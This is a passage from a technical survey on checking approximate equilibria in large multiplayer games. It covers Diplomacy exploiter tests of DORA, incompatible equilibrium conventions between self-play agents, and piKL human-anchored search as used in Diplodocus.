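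To avoid this mistake, the program would have to score the first unit's order by its best completion, and with 17 units there are about 4 × 10²² completions to compare. The same difficulty arises in the road networks, where the attacker's tree has one path for every route, so finding the best path is the same NP-hard problem as finding a best response.

A program that draws many complete actions and keeps the best may still miss a better one. It is therefore only an approximate best-response oracle, and the gain from the best deviation it finds is a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating.

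## Checking an approximate equilibrium, and which equilibrium is found

When a program returns strategies for a large game, the user doesn't know how much a player could gain by deviating from them. Even if no player could gain anything, the other players may be following a different equilibrium.

### What a check has to compute

An exact NashConv requires each player's best response, and finding that means considering every alternative.

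Sampling can check an approximate equilibrium even when there are many players. In the game where seven players choose among 21 Diplomacy programs, one can draw joint actions from the proposed strategies and, for each draw, compute 147 payoffs, one for each program each player could choose while the others keep their drawn actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 174,000 draws are enough to estimate every player's gain from switching programs to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This requires about 26 million payoffs, or 0.2% of the full table.

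Checking an approximate equilibrium becomes infeasible when a single player has 10²⁰ actions. In a stochastic game, a player can also deviate at many states at once, so the best response is a whole policy. A checker can then search only some of the alternatives, so it finds only a lower bound on the possible gain from deviating.

The loss that Gemp and colleagues proposed in 2023 gives an upper bound on NashConv in one-shot games, but the range of the estimator that takes the least computation grows with the cube of the number of actions. With 10²⁰ actions, the range is about 10⁶⁰, so no feasible number of samples would give a useful bound.

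A checker can also look for deviations only within the restricted game that the program solved. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) does this for an agent that plays VGC, a competitive Pokémon format in which both players choose their moves simultaneously. In that game, a best response to the agent's mixed strategy gained only 0.0004 per decision on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Against an agent that always submitted its most likely action, the gain was 0.117. Neither figure accounts for actions missing from the candidate lists or errors in the network that evaluates positions.

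### Training programs to exploit DORA

In France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained *exploiters*, programs that learn to beat one fixed opponent. Their strongest exploiter works as follows:

1. It starts with copies of DORA's value network and proposal network.
2. On each turn, it computes DORA's mixed strategy for the position.
3. It runs regret matching for itself only, while DORA's orders come from that fixed strategy. The result approximates a best response for the turn instead of an equilibrium.
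4. It trains both networks on the results, so the value network learns to prefer positions where DORA will be easier to exploit later.

They compared it with a version that trains only the value network and with a standard reinforcement learning method, actor-critic, that treats DORA as part of the environment. Equally strong players would each win 50%, and the standard errors are at most 0.7 percentage points.

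| Exploiter | Wins against DORA | Wins against DORA with double oracle during play |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 77.0% | Not run |
| Starts from DORA, trains the value network only | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Starts from DORA, trains both networks | 90.5% | 85.8% |

If the strongest exploiter played each side equally often, its results imply a NashConv of at least 2 · 0.905 − 1 = 0.81. The maximum is 1, reached when exploiters win every game from both sides. DORA's strategies are therefore far from an equilibrium, even though they beat people.

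The table also shows how much the bound depends on the exploiter. Using only actor-critic would have given a bound of 77%, and nobody knows what a better exploiter than the third would achieve. Searching for extra actions during play lowered the exploiter's win rate to 85.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues interpret as a reduction in exploitability. Exploitability probably did fall, but this isn't certain because the win rates with and without the search are both lower bounds.

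The human opponents ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th at this variant on webDiplomacy, and none of them had a winning record. The exploiter had an advantage over them because it could run DORA's search and average three samples of the resulting strategy, whereas people see only the orders that DORA submits. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the exploiter also had an easier task than DORA, because it needs only good replies to one fixed strategy, while DORA has to balance its probabilities so that no such replies exist.

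### Few-shot exploitability

People could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. Anthony and colleagues therefore measured *few-shot exploitability*, which is how well an opponent does with very little information. Their exploiter plays against six copies of a program using sampled best response, and it samples the copies' actions only one, two or four times per turn. Its candidate actions come from the network that imitates humans, and its value network comes from a separate training run.

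They also tried stronger exploiters that use the program's own value network and take half of their candidates from the program itself. These are the exploiters' scores above an equal share, with four draws:

| Program | Few-shot exploiter | Strongest exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 12.9 points | 34.1 points |
| FPPI-1 | 26.2 points | 36.4 points |
| FPPI-2 | 14.0 points | 41.1 points |

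An equal share is 14.3%, so the strongest exploiter of iterated best response scores about 48%, as given in the main text. The margin against FPPI-2 corresponds to a score of about 55%.

Few-shot exploitability fell during training, but the strongest exploit that Anthony and colleagues found hardly changed. Over the same period, nearly every saved version of a program beat the versions before it. Consistently beating earlier versions is therefore poor evidence of progress towards equilibrium.

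The few-shot measure can also mislead. Anthony and colleagues note that programs could be hard to exploit without being good at the game if they all played prearranged moves and united against anyone who deviated. The bound can also be very loose. When iterated best response used its own search during play, a few-shot exploiter with one draw scored 2.7 points below an equal share. The best possible exploiter cannot score below an equal share, because it could get that much by copying the program.

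### Exploiter tests since 2025

*NashPG* (2025) uses the same approach. It computes exact exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature card games. In larger games, it trains a new exploiter for 10,000 updates against each version of the program and also runs 1,024 games against each rival method.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate exploiter for each position in the bidding order. Exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. This suggests Solly improved, but a stronger exploiter might still find large weaknesses in the later versions.

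To reduce this risk, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different learning methods and reports the best result. One method was REINFORCE, and the other two reached at least 94% of its value. This agreement makes a badly trained exploiter less likely, although all three could miss the same deviation.

Matches against ordinary opponents cannot replace these tests. In *PokaiTrainer*, two versions of the agent with different solvers did about equally well against fixed opponents over 2,048 games, but their results against an exploiter differed by 34 percentage points.

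Knowing that a program closely imitates expert players does not avoid the difficulty either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) considers the smallest possible gain from deviating, given how closely the program matches the experts. Computing this bound is intractable in general, even in two-player one-shot games, because it would reveal which actions an approximate Nash equilibrium uses.

### Two equilibria that do not fit together

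Even a perfect exploiter test would not show which equilibrium the other players expect. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. They take it only if one attacks and the other supports, in which case the attacker gets 3 and the supporter gets 2.

| | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 supports |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Player 1 supports | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one with each player as the attacker. In a third equilibrium, each player attacks with probability 3/5 and earns 1.2 on average. NashConv is zero at all three. But if the players follow different pure equilibria, either both attack or neither does, and both get 0.

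In two-player zero-sum games, the players can use strategies from different equilibria without loss. In other games, the choice of equilibrium can disrupt the computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the conditions under which Nash-Q converges. Either every stage game encountered during learning must have a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or every one must have a saddle-point equilibrium. The players must also consistently use that kind of equilibrium in their updates. If they use different equilibria, learning can diverge.

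More computation does not solve this problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example. A program that learned to communicate by exchanging messages only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### DORA among strangers

Seven-player Diplomacy gives large-scale evidence of this problem. In each test, one program plays against six copies of another, and equally good programs would average 14.3%. SearchBot (Gray et al., 2020) searches one turn ahead with networks trained on human games. *HumanDNVI-NPU* starts from such networks and trains like DORA, except that it has no double-oracle step and keeps taking its candidate actions from the human-trained network.

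| Single program | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single SearchBot does badly among six DORAs, and a single DORA does badly among copies of SearchBot, so DORA is not simply the weaker agent. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time with a different random seed. One copy of the first version scored 7.5% against six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. Both scores are below an equal share, and a difference in method cannot explain this because both versions used the same method and no human data.

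Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that training leads to different equilibria depending on where it starts. Their example is a mismatch between attack and support, like that of the two allies.

The results show that the programs follow incompatible conventions, but not that those conventions are equilibria. A single SearchBot is only one possible deviator, and a trained exploiter might do much better against six DORAs. The scores also depend on playing strength. A version of DORA trained from scratch without double oracle scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and brief further training with double oracle raised this to 8.0%.

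Starting from human play helps only while the program stays close to it. HumanDNVI-NPU's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated its source of candidate actions scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

### Following the logit path

In almost all games, players who agree to trace the logit path from uniform play reach the same equilibrium without having to discuss which one to choose.

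However, the path can lead to a poor equilibrium. In Share or Grab, it ends with both players always choosing Grab and getting 1 each, although always sharing is worth 4. In the example with the two allies, the players are interchangeable, so a path that treats them alike can end only at the mixed equilibrium worth 1.2. The players must also agree on the method, so a program gains nothing by following the path if the other players are people with different habits.

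### Anchoring the search to human play

A program that has to play with people can look for an equilibrium near their usual behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called *piKL*. It first trains a network to imitate human games. If h(a) is the probability that this network gives to action a, and π is the player's mixed strategy, the player maximises

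expected payoff − λ · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/h(a)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the player copies the human model and grows as the player more often chooses actions that people rarely take. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to h(a) · exp(u(a)/λ), where u(a) is its expected payoff. If the human model is uniform, the penalty becomes the entropy bonus, and the result is a logit equilibrium with temperature λ.

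Suppose that in the example with the two allies, people in player 1's role attack 90% of the time and people in player 2's role support 90% of the time. With λ = 1, the adjusted game has only one equilibrium, in which player 1 attacks 99.4% of the time and player 2 supports 98.5% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the payoffs outweigh the penalty, so the opposite arrangement, in which player 1 usually supports and player 2 usually attacks, is an equilibrium again. The anchor therefore has to be strong enough to exclude rival conventions, but a stronger anchor also makes the strategies copy more human mistakes.

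Jacob and colleagues prove that the average strategy's divergence from the human model is at most about D/λ, where D is the largest possible payoff. For payoffs up to 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which would still allow a player to always choose an action that people take once in 22,000 turns. The evidence for human-like play therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as high against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, piKL scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% better. DORA's preferred order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

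Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) built this search into self-play training. Their program, *Diplodocus*, keeps the same human model throughout, which limits the drift that DORA showed. It also draws λ at random during the search, to prepare for players who resemble the model to different degrees. It chooses its own moves with a small λ, so it mostly maximises its score against such players.

They tested four programs with 62 human participants in 200 games. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Every program played 50 games:

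| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger anchor in training) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker anchor in training) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot (trained as a best response to the imitation network) | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, so the results do not reliably distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. They do show a clear gap between Diplodocus and DORA, although both learned through self-play.

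Later programs also used the anchor. According to Xu and colleagues, Cicero trained its networks with a piKL variant called CoShar-piKL, which used up to 448 graphics processors to generate games. DipLLM learned from targets that piKL produced.

Anchoring needs a large record of human games, and it reproduces the conventions of those players, which other groups may not share. Its equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games, which don't have the selection problem. A program that scores well among people in a game like Diplomacy fits in with them, but a trained exploiter might still beat it.

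### Choosing by a criterion

A designer can also specify which equilibria are better. In 2023, Gemp and colleagues suggested adding such a criterion to their loss, so that the program could look for an approximate equilibrium whose *welfare*, the players' total payoff, exceeds a threshold, or for the one nearest to current play. They describe this as an ad hoc solution for each application.

In a small game, a program can compare the equilibria directly. Gemp and colleagues searched a seven-player, two-action game that appears to have five symmetric equilibria, and they list the welfare at each one. Direct comparison isn't possible in large games. Deciding whether a good enough equilibrium exists is NP-hard, and Austrin and others showed in 2011 that even approximate versions of the problem are hard.

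Adding a welfare term to the loss can also move the solution away from equilibrium. In one-shot Share or Grab, mutual sharing has a welfare of 4 and a NashConv of 2, while mutual grabbing has a welfare of 2 and a NashConv of 0. If the loss is NashConv minus w times welfare, mutual sharing has a lower loss than mutual grabbing whenever w is above 1, even though it is not an equilibrium.

Some learning rules also favour good equilibria. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies and test those beliefs against what they observe. A player adopts new beliefs at random when a test fails, and occasionally without a failed test. Changes without a failed test become less likely as the player's payoff rises, so the players tend to leave equilibria that are bad for someone. Yang and Wu prove that play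 in any finite one-shot game converges to approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's transformed payoff. Babichenko's bound on payoff queries still applies, so convergence takes exponentially long in some games with many players.

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) instead steers learning in general-sum stochastic games towards correlated equilibria that are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the example with the two allies, a coin flip could decide who attacks, giving each player 2.5 on average rather than 1.2. This requires both players to see the same flip, and players who have never met may not have a shared coin.
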